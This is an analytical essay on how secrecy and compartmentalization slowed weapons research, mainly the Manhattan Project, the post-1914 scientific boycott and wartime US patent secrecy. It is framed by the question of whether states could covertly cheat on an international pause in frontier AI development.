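# Productivity Costs of Secrecy in Covert Research and Weapons Programs

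## How secrecy can slow a research program

The productivity cost of secrecy is the output or time that a research program loses because it hides its work. A secret program divides knowledge among its staff, hires from a small pool and may have to put its buildings underground. Historians and economists know these effects mainly from weapons work, such as the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War, Soviet military science and the nuclear programs that smaller states hid from inspectors.

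That history is now relevant to AI policy. Some researchers want states to agree to halt or slow the development of more capable AI, and the obvious worry is that someone will cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists a covert state project with secret data centers first among possible violators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) drafts such an agreement and includes secret state projects inside member countries among the ways it could fail.

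Inspection would catch some of this. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why it seldom catches everything. A state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access, but the same access shows an enemy where its forces are weak. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for that reason. AI research is also harder to spot than most weapons work. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing ideas at scale takes far more chips, which are easier to find.

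A determined state could probably cheat on a mutual pause for a while. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how long a state has to respond to a rival's secret advance during such a pause. In the model, the cheating state does research in secret as efficiently as it would in the open. If secrecy slows research, the other state has longer to notice and respond than it does in the model.

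A restraint deal would also deliberately hold back the cheater's competition, which is open AI development. Development is open if it is declared and lawful, whether or not anyone publishes its methods. A covert project could run at half its normal speed and still gain on a lawful competitor that has stopped.

### Classified and covert programs

A covert program hides its existence because discovery would bring punishment, attack or the end of an agreement. Most of the famous secret programs, including the Manhattan Project, were classified rather than covert. Their contents were secret, but they did not need to hide from inspectors or from states that would punish them.

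Classified and covert programs both restrict information inside the organization. Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, distinguish external secrecy, which keeps foreign rivals out, from internal secrecy, which keeps colleagues, overseers and even superiors in the dark. Agencies adopt internal secrecy to sustain external secrecy, because spies and leakers can only pass on what they have seen. A classified program can build a huge plant in plain view and hide only what happens inside, whereas a covert program must also disguise its buildings, hiring and purchases. Evidence from classified programs is therefore useful for estimating the delays caused by divided knowledge and security checks, but much less useful for estimating those caused by concealment. Other things equal, secrecy probably slows a covert program at least as much as a classified one.

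### Where the time goes

Compartmentalization means giving workers only the information their own tasks require. This slows research because useful ideas often come from seeing two results together, and because a mistake can go unnoticed for months when the one person who would recognize it works in another compartment. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that "special access" limits, which reduce the number of people allowed access to a subject, were more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs.

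Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit staff. Recruits must pass a security check, which takes time and turns some of them away, and those who pass give up publishing, the usual route to a scientific reputation. The task force heard that laboratories doing highly classified work were having more and more trouble recruiting the most capable people. One member thought American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade if the trend continued. Some of that trouble surely came from the politics of 1970, when many academics wanted nothing to do with the military.

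A program that neither publishes nor sells its work also loses criticism from outsiders and customers. Harrison (2017), in *Secrecy and State Capacity*, a review of research in the former Soviet archives, reports that weapons designers in the 1930s used secrecy to fend off potential buyers and competitors. This removed the people most likely to tell the designers that a design was bad.

Covert programs choose sites and layouts that are hard to see, which are rarely the ones an engineer would choose for output. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) judged that Iran's leaders had concluded that building a bomb meant going underground, because secret enrichment plants are harder for inspectors to detect than cheating at declared ones. Tunnels are expensive to dig and hard to enlarge.

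A buyer that cannot give its name orders through front companies or other intermediaries, which adds delay and expense. The people who will use a machine may also be unable to ask its maker why it doesn't work. Harrison's best example comes from the Soviet labor camps, whose existence was a state secret. After a 1947 law raised the penalties for careless disclosure, a camp commandant could not legally tell suppliers, the railway or the bank that the camp existed. Business slowed for a time and then resumed through workarounds.

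Secrecy can also keep information from leaders. Harrison found that when Mikhail Gorbachev's government tried in the 1980s to work out what the Soviet Union spent on defense, nobody knew, because earlier officials had hidden the costs so thoroughly. A leader in that position cannot tell a failing project from a successful one and may keep funding both.

How much secrecy slows a program depends on the stage of the work. The task force thought secrecy was most useful near design and production, where there are drawings and manufacturing techniques to protect, and it wanted research and most early development left open. Engineers finishing a settled design have less need for unexpected ideas from outside their group than scientists who don't yet know what will work.

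### How secrecy can help

Some secretive organizations have excellent records. Joseph and Poznansky point to satellites and the internet, among other inventions, as ideas that began with small, secretive teams in national security agencies. Their explanation turns on who takes the blame. A researcher has a risky idea that needs a pilot study. The manager thinks too little of it to deploy it untested, and the pilot itself carries a political cost, *k*, for whoever authorizes it. Let λ be the chance that the pilot turns out well enough for the manager to go ahead, *B* the expected benefit in that case, and *c* the political cost of deployment. The manager refuses the pilot when

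λ(*B* − *c*) < *k*.

If the researcher runs the pilot secretly, the researcher bears *k*. But the manager will later authorize deployment, so the researcher bears only a fraction *x* of that cost, and finds the pilot worthwhile when

λ(*B* − *xc*) > *k*.

Both conditions can hold at once, even for two people with identical aims and costs. With the invented values λ = 0.2, *B* = 10, *c* = 4, *x* = 0.25 and *k* = 1.5, the manager expects 1.2 from the pilot and refuses, while the researcher expects 1.8 and goes ahead. Under secrecy, the idea therefore gets a trial that an open agency would have refused.

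This argument is mainly about which ideas get a trial, not how fast the trial goes. The model also implies that organizations drop a larger share of ideas after secret research than after open research. The benefit depends on hiding the pilot from someone who would have refused it. A covert project that a head of state personally ordered already has permission, so I expect it to gain less from this mechanism than a CIA team did.

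Secrecy can also protect money. Joseph and Poznansky describe "unvouchered" funds, which the CIA and parts of the military can spend on research without explaining its purpose. Harrison notes that secret Soviet plants could get supplies when ordinary ones could not. Secrecy may also make it easier to concentrate staff, at least in wartime. The Defense Science Board task force observed that most of the best American scientists and engineers worked full time on classified research during the Second World War, so even a project with a short access list could draw on varied minds. The task force doubted that anyone could repeat this in 1970. Much of the advantage comes from priority, since a government at war would have given its most urgent project money and talent whether or not the project was secret.

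### Separating secrecy from other handicaps

Strictly defined, a secrecy cost is the output or time a program loses because it is secret, compared with an open program that has the same money, people, equipment and outside supply. Equal supply means that the same goods are on sale to both programs. If the covert program waits longer for them because it must disguise the buyer, the extra wait is a secrecy cost.

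Isolation is a lack of access to foreign science, suppliers and experts, whether or not the program is secret. A state under sanctions would suffer from it even if it published everything. Covert weapons programs are often isolated too, so it is easy to blame secrecy for shortages that isolation caused, such as the lack of a machine tool that no one would have sold them even if the program were public.

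Isolation hurts most when the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from experienced colleagues and find hard to write down. A program that steals a drawing of a part may still need years to learn how to make it.

Spillover is progress that one project gains from others' work, whether published, leaked, sold or stolen, and it can make a secret program look more productive than it is. According to War on the Rocks, Northrop's early work on using diffraction theory to reduce an aircraft's radar return was unclassified, and the Air Force made it available to Lockheed, a competitor, before stealth research came under tight secrecy in 1977. Lockheed's secret work therefore began with openly shared research. A restraint deal could cut off such spillover, since a leader that halts leaves less new work to copy. In Gan's illustrative calibration, 81% of a follower's initial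 progress comes from the leader.

### What "slower" means

A secret program may be slower than the same program run openly, and the difference is its secrecy cost. Whether it is slower than a rival's program also depends on resources, spillover and how hard the rival is trying. Some programs never finish, because their sponsors give up or another state finds and stops them.

A secret program can fail regardless of how much secrecy slows it. Syria secretly built a reactor, and the MIT political scientist Vipin Narang told MIT News in 2022 that it was within weeks of completion when Israeli jets bombed it in 2007. The attack left the program with nothing.

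Delay also raises the chance of discovery. In MIT News' *Making sense of nuclear threats*, Narang remarked that hiding "forces inefficiencies into the process" and gives other countries time to detect a program. Suppose a project has a 3% risk of discovery each month. If it takes 24 months, it has a 48% chance of finishing undetected. If secrecy stretches the same work to 36 months, that chance falls to 33%, so a modest slowdown can harm a program more by exposing it than by postponing its results.

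### The missing comparison and the biased sample

Nobody has run the same large program twice, once openly and once in secret. Joseph and Poznansky say that their claim about secret innovation is counterfactual, and Harrison makes a similar admission about the talent that Soviet security checks may have wasted. Researchers usually compare different programs instead, but governments tend to hide what they care about most and fund it generously, which makes secrecy look less damaging to productivity. Covert programs in poor or sanctioned states bias the comparison the other way.

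Fields that went from secret to open offer a better comparison. The Defense Science Board task force believed that the American lead in microwave electronics and computers grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research, and that reactor research sped up after declassification in the mid-1950s. Openness probably helped, but how much is unknown, because the task force gave no figures and commercial demand was growing over the same years.

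The record of covert programs is also skewed, because it consists largely of programs that somebody found. The Washington Institute lists Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran as states that tried to produce weapons material at undeclared sites, and other states caught all five before they succeeded. South Africa did build nuclear weapons in secret, and most of the world learned of them only when its government announced them in 1993, after dismantling them. If it had not disclosed them, the known cases would make secrecy look even less effective.

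In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss a state that is arming but never raises a false alarm, so an alarm proves that a state is arming, while the absence of one is only weak evidence that it is not. A list of programs detected this way will contain real programs but omit an unknown number of others. Slow programs are exposed to detection for longer, so they are more likely to be on the list, and averages taken from it will tend to overstate how much secrecy slows a program down. Governments that considered hiding a program but decided against it because of the drawbacks create a bias in the other direction, since they leave no failed program to count.

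## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the classified program that built the first atomic bombs, had almost every advantage a government could give it. Its members began complaining during the project that secrecy hampered their work, so there is plenty of firsthand testimony.

The US Army took over American atomic research in mid-1942. General Leslie Groves, an engineer who had been running the Army's construction work, took command that September. Scientists in Chicago worked out how to make plutonium in a nuclear reactor, and a plant at Hanford, Washington, made it in large quantities. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

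### Groves's rules

According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, a civilian research committee had required compartmentalization in uranium work since June 1940, before Groves took command. The Army extended it beyond the laboratory to almost everything else, limiting workers to the information their own jobs required and organizing them into small teams that could not discuss or inspect each other's work.

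The Army split up blueprints so that nobody with one part could work out the design of the whole plant. Manufacturers were not allowed to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Plant managers divided their orders for raw materials among several suppliers to hide what the materials were for. Most workers did not know exactly what their plant made, and officials gave those at one Oak Ridge plant a plausible but false explanation.

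Information moved between sites under written agreements that specified what people could exchange and how. Anything else needed special permission from Groves or his deputy. In June 1943 Groves settled the terms for Chicago and Los Alamos with the laboratories' heads, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer. The agreement allowed only named people to exchange data, and only if the data would help the work at both sites. It ruled out exchanges about production reactors, weapons and schedules. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the terms might be too strict, and within weeks Oppenheimer was unhappy with his laboratory's links to the other sites.

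Staff at the production sites learned even less about the bomb. In his memoir *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the Army wanted to keep all of the laboratory's information in one place. Senior staff at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked. Groves was one of the few people who saw everything. In an interview held by the Nuclear Museum, he described spending a day with the Chicago scientists and then taking the train to Hanford or Los Alamos.

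The main purpose of the secrecy was to keep Germany and Japan from learning about the bomb, because they might then speed up their own work and the Allies would lose the element of surprise. Groves applied the secrecy rules to allies and politicians too. British scientists who arrived in late 1942 thought compartmentalization had already made efficient work impossible, and they soon found the Americans using it as an excuse to withhold information from them.

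### Szilard's eighteen months

The best-known estimate of the delay came from Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory who had helped persuade the American government to study uranium. On December 10, 1945, he told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Leviero reported the hearing in the New York Times article *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*.

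Szilard based the figure on his view that American scientists should have known by autumn 1940 that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. Different people knew different parts of the argument, and the secrecy rules kept them from combining what they knew. British scientists, who could talk freely among themselves, worked it out and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard thought that if the Americans had worked it out in 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the Allied invasion of Europe in June 1944. An Associated Press report of the hearing quotes him as dating the earlier bomb to "about the spring of 1944 according to my best guess."

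These dates do not give the eighteen-month delay he claimed. Autumn 1940 to the middle of 1941 is about nine months. Spring 1944 to the first test, in July 1945, is about fifteen months. He would need other delays to make up the difference.

The missed conclusion also came two years before Groves took command. The secrecy rules in 1940 came from the civilian committee, although newspapers presented Szilard's testimony as an attack on Army secrecy. His example can count against compartmentalization in general, but it is little evidence against the stricter version that Groves enforced.

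Secrecy was only part of the reason the Americans missed this. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history published by the Department of Energy, physicists had shown by March 1940 that uranium-235 was the form of uranium that splits when slow neutrons hit it. A bomb needed fast neutrons, and nobody could test those without a sample enriched in uranium-235, which did not exist. The Americans therefore lacked data as well as open discussion. But the British had no enriched sample either, and they worked it out from theory. That is a good reason to take Szilard seriously, although Britain was already at war and so also had more reason to think hard about bombs.

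Had the insight come earlier, the bomb probably would have too, though not by as many months. After the British message of mid-1941, more than a year passed before the United States was ready to build anything large. In a 1965 interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves said he had expected to start drawing up construction plans when he took over and was surprised at how far the scientists were from that point. In 1940 the country was still at peace and might have moved even more slowly. Nine months is therefore a generous estimate of the delay this mistake caused.

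Szilard was not a neutral witness. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, a short biography, describes him as a frustrated outsider for much of the war. Groves once drafted a letter proposing to intern him as an enemy alien, and kept him under surveillance even after security officers recommended stopping. By December 1945 Szilard was also campaigning over the law that would govern atomic energy. He objected to secrecy among colleagues but not to secrecy in general. In 1939 he had urged physicists in America and France to stop publishing on chain reactions.

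Szilard's second complaint was about plutonium. Security rules kept American scientists from discussing production methods with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a process that he considered better than the American one. If he was right, the Americans lost the chance to use a better method. But the Canadians developed it while cut off from American work, which complicates his argument against secrecy.

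Other critics did not quantify the losses. In December 1942, Compton suggested exempting more senior people from compartmentalization because poor exchange of information was slowing problem-solving. In September 1945, the physicist James Franck conceded that the Army had needed to be strict, but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

### The danger at Oak Ridge

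At Oak Ridge, secrecy rules nearly caused a fatal accident, according to Feynman's memoir. Chemists practicing uranium purification kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in their samples, and instructions from Los Alamos did not help. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and look, but the Army at first refused because of its policy on information. When Segrè got in, he saw workers wheeling around a large tank of uranium solution. He asked whether they meant to handle the enriched material the same way, and they said they did, unaware that it could be dangerous.

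The Army had considered the risk, but its officers knew only part of the physics. They knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at one time. They did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective at causing fission, which was common knowledge at Los Alamos. A much smaller amount of uranium-235 in solution can therefore start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation.

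Oppenheimer sent Feynman to inspect the plant, where Feynman found more hazards than Segrè had, including boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules reliably unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant otherwise. The colonel agreed after five minutes' thought. Oak Ridge then set up groups to do its own safety calculations, and engineers began redesigning the plant that would handle the enriched uranium.

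Feynman later said the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention. A burst of lethal radiation was more likely than a large explosion, but even a few deaths could have stopped the work for some time. Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge to fix a measurement problem and noticed the danger by chance. The chemists did not know about the hazard, so they had no reason to ask Los Alamos about it.

The episode led to little more than some travel and redesign, so it is better evidence that secrecy created a risk than that it delayed the project. It also shows a limit of the need-to-know rule, since the officers who decided what the chemists needed to know did not understand the subject well enough to decide.

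### The computing group

The most striking figures come from a small group at Los Alamos that calculated how a bomb would behave. The group used IBM machines designed for business accounts. The machines read numbers from punched cards, did one operation at a time and punched the results on new cards. Many of the operators were young soldiers. The Army had picked them for their technical ability but told them nothing about what the numbers meant.

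By Feynman's account, the group had finished three problems in nine months when he took over. He decided that the operators had to know what they were working on, and Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for Feynman to give a lecture explaining it. Afterward, the operators improved the procedures, worked at night without supervision and finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier monthly rate.

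Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, largely confirms the jump in Feynman's account. He reports that the group had been solving less than one problem a month, then solved twelve between April and July 1945. That is three a month, the same rate Feynman gives. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from telling the operators what they were doing.

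Several other things had changed. The previous supervisor, Stanley Frankel, had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising, and the laboratory moved him to other work in January 1945. Faster multiplying machines had come into use in November 1944. The group had also learned to run up to three problems at once, on cards of different colors, so machines no longer sat idle. Archer attributes a major part of the speedup to this last change.

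If running three problems at once tripled output, Feynman's figures leave a further threefold rise to be explained by everything else, including new machines, better supervision and the lecture. This may understate the lecture's effect. Archer credits the operators with finding the efficiencies after they learned what the work was for, so knowing its purpose may have led them to the idea of running several problems at once.

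Archer thinks the lecture was probably in April 1945, because the group completed nothing in March and a great deal afterward. Since he inferred the date from the rise in output, using it as proof that the lecture caused the rise would be circular.

Telling the operators the purpose of their work very likely still helped. Their military unit had the highest average score in the Army on its general aptitude test, and such people can improve a procedure once they know what it is for. In one rush job near the end of the war, they noticed that an error on one card spread only to neighboring cards in each cycle. They recalculated a small batch around the error while the main deck kept running, then merged the two. Someone who saw the cards as meaningless numbers would have been much less likely to think of this. The ninefold figure is best read as an upper limit on the benefit, for one group that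 had been badly run before.

Secrecy also complicated the installation of the machines. The Army would not tell IBM where the machines were going, so the company could not send anyone to assemble them. The Army got around this easily because it had already drafted John Johnston, whom IBM considered its best maintenance man for this equipment, and could assign him to Los Alamos. The machines arrived three days before he did, and Feynman and two colleagues assembled most of them in the meantime. Johnston had seen a prototype of the faster multipliers at IBM and later suggested them.

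### Why Los Alamos could talk

Los Alamos was much more open internally than the rest of the project. Oppenheimer had argued in 1942 for a single laboratory whose scientists could speak freely to one another, because small groups at separate universities were making slow progress on bomb physics. Groves accepted free discussion among the scientific staff, and in return got an isolated site with guards, censored mail and tight control over outside contact.

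Feynman's recollections show what the scientists gained from talking openly with each other. He arrived with a brand-new doctorate and was soon arguing with Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, who wanted someone to test his ideas against. The famous physicist Niels Bohr also asked for him, because Feynman was willing to say when an idea was bad. Earlier, Feynman's supervisor had sent him to Chicago to learn about every group's problems. One group there had been stuck for three months. Feynman suggested another approach, and a member of the group solved the problem in half an hour. One anecdote from a gifted storyteller can't establish how much such visits usually helped, but it illustrates how a visitor who has talked to several groups can save one of them months.

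The concession did not extend to the machine operators, who worked at the same site but knew nothing about the project for most of a year. Edward Condon, an eminent physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the security policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back." The concession also weakened security, since Klaus Fuchs, one of the physicists there, passed much of what he learned to the Soviet Union.

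Groves believed in compartmentalization more firmly than anyone, but he relaxed it where the hardest scientific problems were. He evidently thought strict rules would do more harm than good there. He kept the rules tight at the plants, where most people followed set procedures to run equipment. The Defense Science Board later took a similar view, that secrecy does less harm near production than in research.

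The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that scientists can work quickly under need-to-know rules, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The scientists who designed the bomb mostly did not work under those rules, at least with each other.

### Groves's defense

Groves denied that secrecy had slowed the project. He called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and wrote that it "greatly improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting." In his view, the project existed to produce a weapon, and scientists who looked into each other's work were satisfying their curiosity at public expense.

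In his 1965 interview, Groves recalled finding the Chicago scientists with five competing ways to cool a reactor. By the end of his first morning there, they had agreed to drop all but two. The scientists had enough information about the alternatives but needed someone to make them choose. They first favored helium and later went back to water, but Groves was probably right that the program could not start building while it kept five options open.

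Groves offered no figures to support his claim that keeping people to their own tasks made them more efficient, and Frankel's case counts against it. Frankel knew what the calculations were for and still got distracted. His operators, who worked under Groves's rule, were slow until someone explained the work to them. A manager can keep people focused with clear goals and deadlines, without hiding the purpose of the job.

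In *Groves and the Scientists*, the historian Stanley Goldberg (1995) gives Groves more credit than most of the scientists did. In Goldberg's view, Groves understood that the scientists' work was crucial but was one of many critical parts of the project, a point that popular histories miss. Goldberg had started with a low opinion of Groves, based on secondary accounts, but later concluded that he "was a genius at putting large organizations together" (quoted by the Library of Congress). Enrico Fermi and Eugene Wigner, by contrast, saw Groves as a bureaucrat with too much power who was in their way.

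Goldberg's point is a reason to treat the scientists' complaints with caution. A physicist in Chicago could see the delays in his own laboratory but had little idea whether they held up the bomb, partly because the rules kept him from learning about the rest of the project. But Groves could have been a superb organizer and still have imposed rules that were too strict, and his success does not show how the same organization would have done with looser ones.

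### Other bottlenecks

For most of the Manhattan Project, a month lost in one laboratory did not delay the bomb, because some other part of the work was going to finish later anyway.

The project first had to get materials and labor in a war economy. In the summer of 1942 its priority rating was too low for it to compete for scarce supplies, and one of Groves's first acts was to obtain the highest rating. When he asked the scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate of the bomb material needed was, they said it was good to within a factor of ten. Groves compared this to asking a caterer to prepare for somewhere between ten and a thousand guests. Freer talk might have narrowed the range a little, but it was wide mainly because nobody had yet made the measurements.

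Separating uranium-235 was slow for reasons that had little to do with secrecy. One method pushed uranium gas through a porous barrier. When Groves first visited the Columbia University group in charge of it, they showed him a piece of barrier about the size of a silver dollar and did not know how to make it in quantity. A second method used enormous magnets. The first magnets at Oak Ridge soon broke down because rust and dirt had got into their cooling oil. Engineers blamed a manufacturer's poor cleanliness standards. By the summer of 1945, the project expected to have enough uranium for only one bomb.

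The plutonium work also had setbacks. In the summer of 1944, measurements on the first reactor-made samples showed that the planned design for a plutonium bomb would not work, and Los Alamos had to reorganize to develop another. Hanford's first large reactor started that September but soon shut down because a by-product was absorbing neutrons, which the reactor's designers had not expected. Substantial amounts of plutonium reached Los Alamos only in 1945, and the laboratory tested a bomb that July.

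Even with perfectly free discussion, Los Alamos could not have exploded a bomb much earlier, because it did not have enough fissile material. Some of the time its scientists lost to secrecy probably made no difference to the final date. Secrecy at the plants that produced the material was more likely to have delayed the bomb, since their output determined the schedule. The failed measurements at Oak Ridge are the best example.

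Szilard's claim partly holds up under this test, because it concerns the start of the project. If the country had begun nine months earlier, the plants could have been finished earlier. It is hard to see how the project could have saved the rest of his eighteen months later on. Only 34 months passed between Groves's appointment and the first test. Cutting eighteen would have left sixteen months to build Oak Ridge and Hanford, produce the material and design the weapons.

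### What money and visibility bought

The project was extremely fast by ordinary standards. It employed well over 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, an enormous sum at the time. Germany, whose government never settled on a coherent strategy, was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Comparing the two programs can't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the German work was also secret and had far fewer resources.

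Ample funding let Groves avoid some of the delays that secrecy and technical uncertainty would otherwise have caused. He could build plants for several methods of producing bomb material at once instead of waiting for his scientists to learn which was best. The project could also afford a large security staff, with eleven branch offices around the country and censors who checked some 370 newspapers. In such a well-funded program, much of the burden of secrecy is extra spending, and secrecy delays completion less than it would in a poorly funded one.

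Secrecy also helped protect the project's funding. The Army at first paid for the project out of general engineering funds. When it needed at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, officials briefed seven congressional leaders, who steered the appropriation through without telling most of their colleagues what it was for. An open program of that size, with no proof that the bomb would work, would have faced many more questions.

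Groves also relaxed his own rules when they hindered the project. Security officers had doubts about Oppenheimer because of his past links with Communists. One recommended telling him that the government knew about those links and would keep the whole project under strict control, and listed replacing him as another option. In July 1943 Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "without delay" because the project could not do without him. Groves later said that speed had been the overriding consideration in all such decisions.

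Above all, the project could tolerate being noticed. The government bought the land for Hanford through public proceedings, some of which went to court. Censors let local newspapers cover the purchase because total silence would have attracted more attention. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state, and officials got the story withdrawn before it spread far. A covert program could not have survived such publicity as easily. Groves could also make the plants as large as he liked and choose sites with plenty of water and power.

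Under these conditions, secrecy may have delayed the project by several months, most of them lost before Groves arrived. The evidence for a longer delay is weak. A program with the same rules would probably lose more time if it also had to disguise its plants and could not draft its supplier's best mechanic.

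## Two natural experiments: the scientific boycott after 1914 and wartime patent secrecy

There are many opinions about secrecy in the Manhattan Project but very few measurements of its effects. Economists have better data on two other episodes that suddenly restricted the flow of knowledge. During the First World War, scientists on each side lost touch with the other side's research. During the Second, the US Patent Office ordered thousands of inventors to keep their inventions secret. Both are natural experiments, meaning that an outside event affected some people much more than others, so researchers can compare the two groups.

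Everyday data can't show how much access to knowledge matters. Papers that cite the best recent research are more likely to become influential themselves, but this could just reflect networks of very productive scientists who cite each other, as the economists behind the First World War study explain in a London School of Economics blog post.

### The boycott

Before 1914, science was highly international, and German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The war separated the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, from the Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists shut their former enemies out of international associations and most conferences. This boycott weakened over time and ended in 1926.

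In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used the arrival stamps on journals in Harvard's library to check how isolated scientists were. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The delivery time for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

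The economists looked at references to research from the preceding five years in 160 leading journals. After 1914, the share going to enemy research fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share going to domestic research. They describe this as an 85% decline, measured against the prewar enemy share, but part of the change was a rise in domestic citations. Since the shares add up to about one, the figures imply that enemy research fell from roughly a quarter of recent references to an eighth.

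Most of the decline in citations of enemy research probably reflects ignorance of new work rather than a refusal to cite it out of spite. Scientists kept citing enemy papers from before the war, which a spiteful author would presumably have dropped too. Scientists in neutral countries also cited foreign work as much as before.

### What isolation did to output

To estimate the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared scientists whose fields had relied on the best enemy research with scientists whose fields had relied on the best research from home. In simplified form, their model is

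*Y* = *β*(*R* × *P*) + scientist effect + year effect + controls.

*Y* is a scientist's yearly publications, measured in standard deviations for the field. *R* is the share of prewar references in that scientist's field and country that went to top enemy research, and *P* is 1 after 1914 and 0 before. The scientist effect removes lasting differences in ability, and the year effect removes changes that affected everyone equally, such as a general wartime slump. *β* is the extra change in output for scientists who had relied on the enemy's best work.

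Germany led the world in biochemistry, and 32% of American biochemists' references to frontier research were to work from the enemy camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. The model implies that after 1914 the biochemists published 0.15 fewer papers a year, or 33% fewer, than if they had relied on foreign work only as much as the biologists did. Italian physicists relied on enemy research even more, and their estimated loss was 55% compared with a field that drew its frontier research entirely from home.

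These fields were among the most exposed, so the typical loss was smaller than a third. For a scientist with average prewar reliance on enemy research, the same coefficient implies a loss less than a third as large as the one for biochemists.

Nearly all the damage seems to have come from missing the very best papers. The economists defined the frontier as the papers that eventually ranked in the top 1%, 3% or 5% by citations, and estimated *β* at −1.73, −0.78 and −0.38 respectively. Losing the same share of references hurt about twice as much when they were to top-1% papers as when they were to top-3% papers. Before the war, scientists had cited the enemy's top-3% papers a little over twice as often as its top-1% papers, so the two definitions imply about the same total loss.

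This makes sense if new ideas usually grow out of a few recent breakthroughs. A scientist who misses an ordinary paper can find a similar one, but has no domestic substitute for one that introduces a new method. Output also fell 5 to 15 times as much among scientists with above-median productivity as among the rest, though they had more output to lose.

The effects extended to major discoveries and later inventions. In a field like American biochemistry, a scientist's yearly chance of publishing work that led to a Nobel nomination fell by about 0.001, roughly its entire prewar level. This estimate rests on only 234 nominees, so it does not show that such discoveries stopped entirely. The economists also searched 2.5 million US patents for words that scientists had introduced in the titles of their papers, such as "magnetron," which appeared 9,638 times. Scientists who had relied on the enemy's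 best research introduced fewer words that inventors later used.

War disrupts research in many other ways, but the result passes most of the obvious checks. It holds after excluding chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas, and after controlling for war deaths. It also appears within the United States, where no battles took place, although the evidence there is weaker. However, the affected scientists had not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. Perhaps a few years of isolation do lasting damage, but something else may also have held these fields back.

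The study measures how much productivity scientists lost through isolation, but these scientists could still publish and talk freely with colleagues at home. The journals also eventually arrived, so a program with no access at all would presumably lose more.

### Sealing patents

The American patent secrecy program of the Second World War restricted the outward flow of knowledge. In July 1940, Congress let the Patent Office keep secret any application whose disclosure might harm public safety or defense. The applicant then received no patent, could not disclose the invention without permission and had no right of appeal. From 1941, violators risked two years in prison. An applicant could offer the invention to the government and ask for compensation later.

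Patent examiners sent sensitive applications to a special office, where staff from up to four agencies reviewed them. A recommendation from one agency was enough to seal an application. By June 1945 the Patent Office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, covering about one in 25 patent applications over the war. In radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, it sealed more than half of the applications in some years. It lifted nearly all the orders at once on November 30, 1945.

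The Patent Office left no single list of the sealed applications. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) traced 8,475 of them, about three quarters of the total, using records from three agencies' archives. These included about 24,000 review forms, boxes of index cards and the Army's lists of inventions that applicants had offered to the government. In the same records he found some 19,000 applications that officials had reviewed and decided not to seal, of which 13,131 became patents. These patents are a much better comparison group than ordinary ones, because an examiner had thought them sensitive too.

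On average, the sealed inventions were still more important than the rest, and later patents cited them more. Gross therefore compared applications kept secret for different lengths of time. An application filed in 1940 could stay sealed for five years, while one filed in 1945 might be released within months. If secrecy itself did harm, sealed applications from early in the war should have fared worse, relative to their comparison group, than those from late in the war.

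### What happened to the firms

Gross first looked at whether firms and other patent owners kept patenting in the technology areas where they had received secrecy orders. The table gives his estimates of how the probability of filing at least one patent in an area changed from the early 1930s, based on the share of the owner's wartime applications there that the Patent Office had sealed. A value of −0.270 means that an owner with every application sealed became 27 percentage points less likely to file, relative to an owner with almost none sealed.

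| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.270 | −0.304 | −0.245 |
| Without government research contracts | −0.396 | −0.382 | −0.255 |
| With government research contracts | 0.119 | 0.088 | 0.026 |
| Fewer than 20 prewar patents | −0.670 | −0.646 | −0.401 |

The estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero for owners with contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran most of the government's wartime research contracting. These contractors already had a customer for secret work, whereas other firms could neither sell their inventions nor keep competitors out of the market.

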